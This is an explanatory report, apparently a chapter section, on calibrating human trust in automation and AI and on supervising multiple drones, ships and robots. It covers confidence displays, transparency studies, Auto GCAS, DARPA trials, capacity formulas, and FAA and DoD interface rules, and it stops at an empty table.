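One way to calibrate trust is to display the machine's confidence in each answer. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 flight instructors, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change during the flight. The pilots who saw these changes stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their response when that response wasn't working.

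Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) found a similar result with 59 drivers in a simulated snowstorm. Drivers who were shown how uncertain the automated car was reported less trust in it and took control faster when they had to. They also spent more time looking away from the road. These findings are compatible because drivers who know when the car is having trouble have less need to watch the road the rest of the time.

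Confidence displays don't always improve decisions. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that people followed an AI's advice more when its displayed confidence was high, as they should, but the final decisions were no more accurate. Having people take over the doubtful cases helps only if they have information the machine lacks. The drone operator in the table benefits from a confidence display only because people in that example see better through smoke.

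The confidence figure also has to be accurate. When the software labels vehicles with 80% confidence, about 80% of those labels should be correct. Engineers can check this on test pictures, but a good decoy may produce a wrong label with high confidence. An operator who is about to lose contact with a drone also needs to know how reliable it will be for the rest of the flight, which the current confidence figure doesn't cover. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to presume that most future operations will have little or no connectivity.

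### Showing reasons and predictions

*Transparency* means showing operators enough about a machine's plans, reasoning and expectations for them to judge it. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model with three levels, which match Endsley's three levels of situation awareness:

1. What the machine is doing and what it is trying to achieve.
2. Why it is doing this, including the constraints it has considered.
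3. What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is.

For a drone that recommends a new route, the first level might show that route as a line on the map. The second would add that the old route passes a radar, and the third would add that the new one leaves 12 minutes of fuel, give or take five.

In 2016 Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model with 30 people who directed uncrewed vehicles defending a base. Software offered two plans and recommended one, but not always the better one. When it also displayed its reasons and uncertainty, participants became better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. They trusted the software more, and their workload and response times did not rise noticeably. Kimberly Stowers and colleagues later used a similar task with 53 people. Fuller displays again improved participants' choices, but they took somewhat longer, which would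 matter much more to an air-defence crew than to a base commander planning a patrol.

Reviews have reached mixed conclusions about whether transparency and explanations help. Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload. Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled experiments on explanations from AI and found that people did no better with an explanation than with the AI's recommendation alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference.

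Explanations can also increase overreliance. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. In a study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made participants think before they saw or accepted advice, for instance by having them answer first. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone, but participants liked them less.

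The difference may be that Mercado's participants could check two plans against the commander's instructions, so the extra information helped them find mistakes. An operator who is given only points in favour of a recommendation has nothing to test it against.

### Letting operators see it fail

Patriot training before 2003 left out the software's known errors. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey studied the effect of including an automated aid's errors in training. They had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and let some of them experience failures of the aid during training. This group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But the training did not reliably stop people from following the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and someone can check more information and still miss the piece that would reveal the error.

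Seeing a machine fail can also lead people to trust it less than they should. In 2003 Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to find camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated detector. Participants who saw the detector make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was more accurate than they were. Telling them why it might err restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted.

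Instructors should therefore show crews the conditions in which the system fails, not just that it can fail. A crew that has seen the drone software work in clear air and fail in smoke can adjust its trust to the conditions. Crews also need to know how often the system fails on operations. If a quarter of the recommendations in a simulator are wrong to keep the session interesting, but only one in 100 is wrong on operations, the crew has practised with too little trust in the system.

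### Adjusting to the operator's trust

A more ambitious idea is for the system to estimate its supervisor's trust and respond to it. Williams and colleagues used their search experiment to build such an estimate. In its simplest form, the model updates trust at each step like this:

**next trust = *a* × present trust + *b* × recent performance + *g***

Recent performance is how quickly the swarm has been finding survivors lately compared with its longer record. The values of *a*, *b* and *g* depend on whether performance is above or below expectations, because people may lose trust faster than they gain it.

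The participants fell into three groups. About 59% responded in much the same way to good and bad performance, 33% lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and 8%, only about four people, lost it slowly and regained it quickly. Models fitted to each group had a smaller worst error than a single model for everybody. For the second and third groups, the group models also did better than models fitted to each individual, probably because one session gave too little data about each person.

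Williams and colleagues leave it to future work to adjust the swarm's behaviour to these estimates. Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada tried a simpler version in 2020. They had 116 people inspect a road for potholes with a simulated drone, either by hand or using its automatic inspection, which was less reliable in bad weather. When someone kept relying on the automatic inspection in conditions where they would have done better by hand, the system displayed a simple warning. These warnings led people to correct their overreliance.

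To detect overreliance, a system needs a measure of its own current reliability, which it could simply display to everyone. Adaptation is more useful for reaching people who have stopped looking at the display. Letting the system also take over or return tasks according to its estimate of the operator's trust would be risky, because that would be an indirect mode change triggered by something the operator can't see.

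### The F-16 that pulls up by itself

Researchers have rarely studied trust in automation that operational crews use every day, but they have done so for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. The pilot may have fainted in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up or concentrated too long on a target.

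The software constantly calculates the path that an automatic recovery would take and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. As the aircraft nears the point where the recovery would barely clear the ground, two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other. At that point, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system.

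The designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked three priorities: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions, in that order. They put staying out of the way ahead of preventing collisions because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that often pulled up when they had the aircraft under control. Air Combat Command also says the system should activate only when it has to. The designers therefore made it wait until almost the last moment. In its first save, in 2014, it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

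Waiting also makes the decision rule easy to satisfy, because a conscious pilot would normally have pulled up by then, and one who hasn't is probably about to crash. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes an extreme case, in which a trainee from an allied country lost consciousness and so had a 100% chance of error.

The count of saves varies by source and date. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory, which helped develop the system, also estimates that it can prevent 98% of controlled flights into terrain. Combined with Weber's figure, this estimate implies that the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

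Joseph Lyons and colleagues surveyed 142 F-16 pilots about the system in 2016. They found that trust depended on the pilots themselves, what they had learned about the system and the circumstances in which they flew. In 2017 Nhut Ho, Lyons and colleagues reported on the first year of interviews with operational pilots. Most trusted the system, though with what the researchers called healthy scepticism. Stories of pilots it had saved increased trust. Pilots tended to blame faults on the hardware, and activations did not damage the system's reputation, though the researchers had expected them to.

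Some pilots' comments, however, suggested that the arrowheads could change how they flew. A pilot who used them to judge how long to stay in a dive would gain time on the target by giving up some of the safety margin. Lyons and colleagues also compared novices with experienced pilots. The two groups trusted the system equally, but novices showed more potential for complacency, which a trust questionnaire alone would have missed.

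Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting the system to two types of jet. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon install it on its F-16s.

Pilots came to trust Auto GCAS because it did one narrow job, seldom interfered and succeeded visibly. Developers of targeting software can also make it a priority not to interfere, but they will find the rest harder to copy. Unlike the ground, targets can move and be disguised. A pilot who has survived a dive also knows that the system was right, but a crew that fires at a distant vehicle may never find out what it was.

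### Measuring trust in an AI pilot

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to measure pilots' trust as it developed during the Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019 and taught software to dogfight. The aim was for pilots to leave close manoeuvring to the software while they managed the wider battle, which they can do only if they don't keep checking on the software.

For early trials at the University of Iowa, engineers fitted a jet trainer with sensors that recorded a pilot's physical responses and gaze. The pilot sat in the back and worked on a battle-management task while a safety pilot in front moved the controls as the software directed, so the software seemed to be flying. If the pilot in the back kept looking up from the task to check what the aircraft was doing, the researchers took this as a sign of distrust.

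This is a clever measure because it captures how much attention the software frees, which is what the programme needed to know. Like other behavioural measures, it can reflect things other than trust, since pilots also look outside out of habit and to check for other aircraft. DARPA has published much more about the flights than about the trust data.

Dogfighting software improved quickly. In August 2020, one program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. In September 2023, the X-62A, a modified F-16, flew dogfights under AI control against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but did not need to during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the software stayed within its limits, but weaker evidence that the pilots trusted it, because a test pilot's instructions set out when to intervene.

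In 2026 the X-62 used infrared sensor data to guide itself into position to intercept a T-38 trainer (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports test flights of other AI-capable F-16s with a human on the loop. Such flights could yield better trust data than a questionnaire. Engineers could replay each override in a simulator to check whether it was necessary, and each near miss to check whether the pilot should have stepped in sooner.

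### The public, cadets and senior officers

Most people in trust experiments are students or members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes the nine-country experiment in which 9,000 adults identified aircraft. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge a partly hidden picture, and could change their answer after receiving advice that was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

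People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as beginners' overconfidence. The drop to 16% is less certain because few people had a strong background in AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions on AI correctly.

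People who already trusted AI more than average changed their answers more often when the AI was described as well tested. The description made little difference to those who trusted AI less. Telling operators about test results may therefore fail to persuade those who most need it.

But changing an answer after hearing from an AI is not necessarily automation bias. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. A person who is close to guessing should usually take advice from a well-tested source. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who listens to an AI than of who relies on it too much.

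Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were also young and had been to university:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which they switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
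| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, adjusted for skill and background | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, which is how calibrated trust should work. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The cause of this difference between cadets and the public is uncertain, because the surveys took place three years apart and the cadets knew more about AI. Judging by the adjusted figures, though, skill at the task does not seem to explain all of it.

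Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that the cadets' training did not reduce unwarranted distrust. The 45% figure is probably too high, because the comparison seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. It covers 516 cadet rounds, close to the expected total of easy rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). A cadet whose correct answer matched the AI's advice had no reason to switch, but would count as having rejected the advice.

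In October 2023, nearly 100 senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in imaginary AI systems whose features varied at random. Lushenko (2026) reports in *AI, trust, and the war room* that average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes. They also trusted it more when a person kept some control and when it was under international regulation. One officer told Lushenko, who also published a shorter account with the Modern War Institute, that a strike system with no accountable human should have "precision above 95% accuracy".

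These officers seem to want good things from AI, but the survey told them how precise each system was, whereas a crew has to find that out. A single threshold, like a single reliability figure, also hides how performance varies with conditions. The drone software in the earlier example would narrowly fail a 95% test overall, but it would pass easily in clear air and fail badly in smoke.

Public samples can reveal effects to look for in crews, such as the influence of a little knowledge, but they are a poor guide to the size of those effects. The West Point results suggest that public samples exaggerate how often trained people follow bad advice. That reassurance applies only where people can check the answer themselves, because Kahn and colleagues compared right and wrong advice only in the easy rounds, in which a careful person could identify the aircraft from the picture. The Patriot crews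 of 2003 had no picture of the aircraft, only a symbol and the data behind it.

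## Supervising several vehicles at once

An operator supervising one drone has to know only that drone's mode, but four drones with five modes each can be in 625 combinations, and the same command may affect each aircraft differently. "Resume" might send the first drone back to its route, make the second skip a waypoint and do nothing to the third because it is landing. Nobody can monitor all of this at once, so operators look at one vehicle at a time and rely on memory for the others.

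Taking over a vehicle is also more disruptive when the operator is supervising several. While the operator deals with one drone, nobody is watching the rest, and their modes may change. The operator then has to rebuild situation awareness for each of them. Armed forces still want one person to supervise many vehicles, because at present one vehicle often occupies several people, as an attack drone in Ukraine can. CSIS sees software as the only way to change this.

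### An estimate of capacity

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, extended a formula from research on ground robots:

**number of vehicles = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

- Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level.
- Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand a vehicle's problem, solve it and send the command.
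- Waiting time is how long a vehicle that needs help waits before the operator starts on it. The operator may be busy with another vehicle or may not have noticed the problem.

Suppose a drone can fly unattended for 120 seconds, needs 20 seconds of the operator's time and waits 10 seconds to get it. One operator can then supervise an estimated 120 / (20 + 10) + 1 = 5 drones. While one drone flies unattended for 120 seconds, the operator can deal with four others at 30 seconds each.

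If no drone ever had to wait, the estimate would be seven. But seven drones would need 140 seconds of work in every 140-second cycle, so the operator could never pause. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell sharply once people were busy more than 70% of the time. With five drones, the operator is busy 100 seconds in every 150, or 67% of the time, close to that threshold.

Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction. Waiting time is the hardest term to estimate because it depends on the number of vehicles, which is what the calculation is meant to find. More vehicles mean longer queues, so a waiting time measured with four drones is too short for eight.

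The estimate also depends on problems being spread evenly over time. Suppose instead that a jammer cuts satellite navigation for all five drones at once. If the operator starts immediately, the first drone has no wait and the fifth waits 80 seconds, during which it flies four kilometres at 50 metres per second. The average wait is 40 seconds, so the formula gives 120 / (20 + 40) + 1 = 3.

### What the simulators showed

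Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula with 12 people, most of them officers or cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person flew two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. They worked with one of four planning aids:

- a table of times and targets
- a timeline showing the same information
- a timeline that also warned of busy periods and suggested changes
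- a timeline with veto control, which left the operator 30 seconds to stop a drone from arming or firing

Most of the delay, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, arose because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. Some forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger area. Including waiting time lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the aid.

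The people whose planning aid suggested changes to the schedule struggled most. They kept trying to perfect the schedule while drones waited. The experiment had only three people per aid, too few to rank the four designs reliably, but it suggests that a helpful planning tool can distract operators from the vehicles.

Veto control had the smallest loss of capacity, 36%. The formula measures time but not whether decisions are right, so this result supports veto control less than it seems to. An operator who lets every drone fire unchecked needs hardly any interaction time and so appears able to supervise a great many. Consent control did better in Ruff's earlier experiment, which measured operators' performance.

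More recent work has examined changes in group size, which will happen when drones crash or join. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones crossing a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload. Adding or removing two drones made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight reduced it. People tended to find the work at least as hard after a small reduction as when the number had stayed the same.

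The viewers were members of the public doing a simple task, and real software would flag most missing drones. But the same unevenness appears in a more realistic experiment in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), where 18 volunteers commanded a group of robots through a language model. Their heart rate and skin conductance rose when a task failed and they had to step in, and stayed fairly steady when the robots could finish by themselves. Average workload is therefore a poor guide to how many vehicles an operator can handle.

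### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme ran the largest field test of one person supervising many machines, sending swarms of small aircraft and ground robots into mock towns on US Army training sites. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that one of the programme's two main teams aimed to have a single operator command more than 150 vehicles. The other team measured its commanders' workload.

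*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on that team's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The swarms included up to 139 aircraft and 44 ground robots, plus up to 100 simulated vehicles. The commander sat in a building with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed them as figures on a model of the town. Printed tags stood in for enemies, bombs and intelligence, and some could disable a robot by radio.

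Adams and colleagues used software that estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from chest strap, microphone and noise meter data. The software classed 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3%, as overload. The researchers answer yes to the question in their paper's title.

That answer needs some qualification, because both commanders had helped build the system, and other people changed batteries, watched for collisions and walked through the launch area to "revive" aircraft. The team also could not measure visual workload, which one commander rated as the largest part of the load, because the commander could not wear an eye tracker with the headset. It used a typical value from a model of another task instead.

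The share of estimates showing overload rose above 3% in some busy periods. On the day DARPA invited visitors, when the plan was to launch all 91 real vehicles at once, it was 16% in the first 35 minutes. The longest continuous overload came shortly afterwards and lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active, how many were out of action and how many needed new batteries. Losing track of vehicles had also been the main source of delay with Cummings and Mitchell's four drones.

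The next day, a network fault disabled the whole swarm. The mobile network connecting the robots kept failing during the first hour and a half, and each time the team restarted it, every vehicle had to restart too. The design assumed a reliable link near the battle, but an opponent would try to block that link.

OFFSET is good evidence that a trained person can give tasks to about a hundred robots, but much weaker evidence that this person could take over any one of them in an emergency. Robots that got in each other's way usually had to resolve the problem themselves, and if they couldn't, the commander could order a "nudge" or send them home.

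### Commanding by plays

OFFSET's commanders could handle so many vehicles because they seldom commanded them one by one. Julie Adams told Oregon State University that the commanders worked like quarterbacks in American football, choosing a play and then adjusting its details.

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman had developed this idea under the name "Playbook". A play is a named plan that is stored in the software and that the operator has learned. The operator calls it and fills in as much detail as the situation allows, and the software works out the rest. In the OFFSET system, a commander who wanted to inspect a building could point at it and choose "Surveil". The software then picked nearby robots with the right cameras, planned their paths and replaced aircraft whose batteries ran low. The commander could also name the exact vehicles, which gave more control but took longer.

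In 2005, Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues had people direct up to eight simulated robots in games of capture the flag. Participants who could combine predefined plays with direct commands generally did better than those limited to one or the other. Plays save time when they fit the situation, and operators can use direct commands in situations the plays' designers did not foresee.

A play can hide what each vehicle is doing. Under "Surveil", one drone may be on its way, another descending between power lines and a third flying home with a low battery. One name covers several modes, the same fault that hid Watchkeeper's false touchdown. When a play failed, a synthetic voice told the OFFSET commander "Surveil failed" but gave no reason. An operator therefore needs a quick way to see the state of each vehicle in a play, what will end the play and what each vehicle will do when it ends.

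### Displays that bring out exceptions

A group display can reduce the work further by showing vehicles together and drawing attention only to those with problems. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes one designed at the German Aerospace Center for a fighter pilot with eight drones. The display arranges information in five levels, from the mission's overall chance of success down to the state of individual engines and weapons. The top three levels are always visible, and the pilot can open the other two. Icons are light grey when all is well, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one.

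In their example, an air-defence missile system appears near the airfield the drones are about to attack. The icons for tasking and for risk to the drones turn red, and the estimated chance of success drops. The software then offers two new plans, which the pilot can compare side by side on the map and the timeline.

Ernst and colleagues developed the display with several fighter pilots but have not yet evaluated it with them. In earlier studies, airline and drone pilots did well with displays built on the same principles. Those studies covered monitoring, which is easier than a fighter pilot's task of choosing between attack plans.

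An overall score can hide what is wrong with a plan. A 40% chance of success might mean that a safe plan misses most of its targets or that an effective one loses most of its drones, so the separate bars for objectives and risk are essential. A grey icon is also only as reliable as the software's information, so the icon for Watchkeeper WK006 would probably have stayed grey until the aircraft hit the runway. The icon for a drone that has lost its link could also stay grey, unless it changes as the drone's last report gets older.

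Some displays show a heat map of the group instead of individual vehicles. This lowers workload, but Hunt and colleagues point out that operators often still need to see individual vehicles to diagnose faults.

### Deciding which alert comes first

When several vehicles need help at once, the order in which the operator helps them can determine how many survive. In the invented example below, five drones need a new route at the same moment, and each takes 20 seconds to reroute. The last four columns show when the operator finishes with each drone, and times in bold are too late.

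| Drone | Time until harm | In screen order | Most urgent first | Most urgent first, noticed 10 s late | Noticed 10 s late, giving up C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 s | 20 s | 100 s | 110 s | 90 s |
| B | 65 s | 40 s | 60 s | **70 s** | 50 s |
| C | 25 s | **60 s** | 20 s | **30 s** | Lost |
| D | 95 s | 80 s | 80 s | 90 s | 70 s |
| E | 45 s | **100 s** | 40 s | **50 s** | 30 s |

An operator who handles the alerts in screen order loses two of the five drones, while one who takes the most urgent first saves them all. If the operator notices the alerts ten seconds late, taking the most urgent first loses three drones, because the operator spends the first 20 seconds on one that can no longer be saved. Skipping that drone would save the other four. An alert list should therefore show how much time is left for each vehicle and whether the operator can still help.

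Software that ranks alerts by urgency has to estimate how much time the operator has to respond to each one, and the estimate may be wrong. Urgency also doesn't measure how serious the consequences would be, so the ranking can place a drone that might fall on a village below one with less at stake. The operator should be able to see why the software ranked an alert where it did, and a slow problem at the bottom of the list needs to move up before it becomes an emergency.

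### Passing one vehicle to somebody else

An operator can also reduce the load by giving a vehicle to a second operator, but this helps only if the second operator has time to spare and the handover is short. A one-minute briefing would use up half of the 120 seconds for which the other drones in the example can fly unattended. Operators should therefore hand over a vehicle before they are overloaded, which requires them or a supervisor to recognise the problem early.

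An operator may do better to hand over the healthy vehicles and keep the faulty one. A drone on a routine route needs a much shorter briefing than a faulty one, and the person who has been following the fault is best placed to deal with it. Hunt and colleagues' results also suggest that having one or two fewer vehicles may not immediately reduce the operator's workload.

Handing part of a group of vehicles to a second operator can hide how the vehicles depend on each other. That operator may send a circling drone home without knowing that it is there to relay signals for two others. Both operators should still see the whole group, with each vehicle clearly marked to show who controls it.

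### Six ships to an operator

Operators of remote ships usually have much more time. MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed merchant ships, proposed that one operator ashore should monitor six ships. The capacity formula gives the same number with invented figures of 60 minutes sailing alone, ten minutes of attention and a two-minute wait for each ship: 60 / (10 + 2) + 1 = 6. In a crowded strait where each ship needs help after 12 minutes, the same operator could manage only two.

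Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, distinguish remote supervision, in which the operator steps in only when needed, from remote control, in which the operator steers in real time. One operator can plausibly handle six ships only under supervision, because steering one leaves the other five unwatched. The review of 100 studies also finds that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, which is when one operator can no longer handle six ships.

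In MUNIN's own simulator trials, Yemao Man and colleagues (2015) found that experienced mariners had difficulty building situation awareness ashore, where they could not feel the ship move. This is indirect evidence against the six-ship proposal, since it does not compare six ships with two or three. But it suggests that the interaction time for a ship in trouble will be longer than a captain on the bridge would need.

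Ship control centres can reduce the risk by assigning a second person in advance. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares describe a backup operator, who follows the ship's data and decides whether to take over, and a standby operator, who waits for a takeover request. The backup role needs more attention, but the operator starts with some idea of what is happening. The extra attention seems worthwhile for a group of ships nearing the same port or storm, because several are likely to need help at once.

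### Fighter pilots and their drones

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme plans to have fighter pilots direct drones while flying their own aircraft. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that the Air Force has ordered two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. It wants at least 500 drones by 2032, with the first entering service around the end of the decade. Pilots of the single-seat F-22 will be the first to direct them from the air.

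Much of the public record on controlling drones from the cockpit comes from manufacturers. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) and The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) each rely on a General Atomics press release. Both flights used the MQ-20, an older drone that stands in for the new designs. The U.S. Air Force (2026) summarised a missile test itself, and 曾 (2026), in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, summarises the Air Force's joint announcement with Anduril of the latest cockpit trial.

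| Date | What happened | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | An F-22 pilot commanded an MQ-20 with a tablet | General Atomics |
| February 2026 (report) | An F-22 pilot changed an MQ-20's waypoints and had it fly patrols and simulated engagements | General Atomics |
| July 2026 | A YFQ-44A, the prototype of the FQ-44, fired a missile at a digital target, with human oversight of the release | US Air Force |
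| October 2026 | An F-22 pilot gave high-level commands to one YFQ-44A, which carried out simulated mission tasks | US Air Force and Anduril |

These flights show that a fighter pilot can send commands to a drone and that the drone's software can carry them out. The October 2026 trial is the most relevant because it used one of the designs the Air Force is buying, but it involved only one drone and so provides little evidence about supervising several. The Air Force has also begun to let operational crews shape the tactics. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes an exercise in which an operational unit flew a series of YFQ-44A sorties alongside the test wing.

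The claims about workload are less well supported by evidence. After the first F-22 flight, a Lockheed Martin executive told reporters that the future lay in "simple and intuitive interfaces in the cockpit", according to Breaking Defense (2025). On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, said the service still had to achieve that simplicity. He said information was already overwhelming operators and warned that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected".

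Trevithick notes that officials and companies have suggested anything from three to eight drones per fighter, and that the number the Air Force now expects is unclear. Under the capacity formula, a successful flight with one drone cannot determine the number, because there is no queue for the pilot's attention and there are no other drones to lose track of. To choose a number in that range, the Air Force would have to measure how long drones wait for a pilot who is also under fire.

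## What civil and military rules require and how designs are tested

A manufacturer that wants two pilots to fly a new airliner must first show a regulator that they can do so safely, while an air force can order one pilot to direct six drones without that step.

### The crew-error rule for airliners

In the United States, that duty comes partly from 14 CFR 25.1302, a regulation for cockpit equipment that the FAA adopted in 2013. It starts from the premise that trained, competent crews make mistakes. The manufacturer has to show that:

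- the crew have the controls and information they need, in a clear form and as quickly as the task demands
- the crew can tell what their own actions have done to the aircraft, if safety depends on knowing it
- the equipment behaves predictably and lets the crew intervene
- the crew can manage the errors that one can reasonably expect in service, "to the extent practicable"

The requirement on errors does not cover clumsy hand flying or sabotage. The requirement to show crews the effects of their actions closely fits Asiana flight 214, in which the pilot put the autothrottle into HOLD by moving the levers. The Boeing 777 was designed two decades before the rule, but a manufacturer that proposed the same autothrottle behaviour today would have to explain how the crew would know about it.

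Manufacturers can use several kinds of evidence, from comparison with an approved design to simulator trials and test flights. Under FAA guidance, equipment that is new, complex or tightly linked to other systems should receive closer scrutiny. The regulation has no pass mark for "predictable", so the manufacturer and the regulator have to agree on one. The regulation's main strength is that the manufacturer bears the burden of proof.

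### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In response, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

Boeing had considered this hazard and assumed that pilots would notice the movement, pull back on the control column, correct the trim and, if the movement continued, switch off the stabiliser's motor. The NTSB found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that caused it, so the pilots in the simulator had only the movement to deal with. In the crashes, the failed sensor's false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column,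 and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

According to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. But the night before the first crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, worked out that they should switch off the motor, and landed safely, so the design would have passed a test that used only that crew.

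The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that a failure would trigger, and to have other manufacturers do the same for their airliners. It also asked the FAA to develop proper methods for validating assumptions about how pilots respond, and then to write those methods into its rules. It wanted design standards, too, for tools that help a crew see which of many alerts matters most.

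The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the column. Pilots must train for it in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose such safety-critical functions to the FAA. A general method for catching wrong assumptions is harder to find than a fix for one aircraft, but it matters more for a drone whose crew nobody has studied yet.

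### Interface clauses for weapons

The closest equivalent for American weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions fall to the operator and which to the system. The interface must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

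The directive sets these requirements as general policy and as a duty of the services that design the weapon. They are also among the points that three senior officials must verify before an autonomous weapon enters service. But the directive exempts many weapons from that senior review, including supervised ones that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden attack. A close-in gun such as Phalanx is exempt, and a Patriot battery guarding a base probably is too. The senior officials therefore need not examine the displays of some of the weapons whose crews have the least time to think, although the policy on interfaces still applies to these weapons.

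The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. The interface requirements still apply, but the review no longer checks that they have been met. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so an American equivalent of Watchkeeper would not have to meet it.

MIL-STD-1472, the American military's human-engineering standard, covers both armed and unarmed equipment, but it binds a manufacturer only if the contract cites it. It contains hundreds of design criteria for controls, labels, displays and alarms. Britain's JSP 936 (2024), a defence ministry directive on dependable AI, is closer to a management system. It applies the ministry's ethical principles throughout an AI system's life and requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for those principles. One principle requires that the people concerned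 adequately understand an AI system and its outputs, and that the system be designed to make this possible. The directive may not cover software that uses no AI, such as conventional landing logic.

| Requirement | Can an engineer test it as written? |
|---|---|
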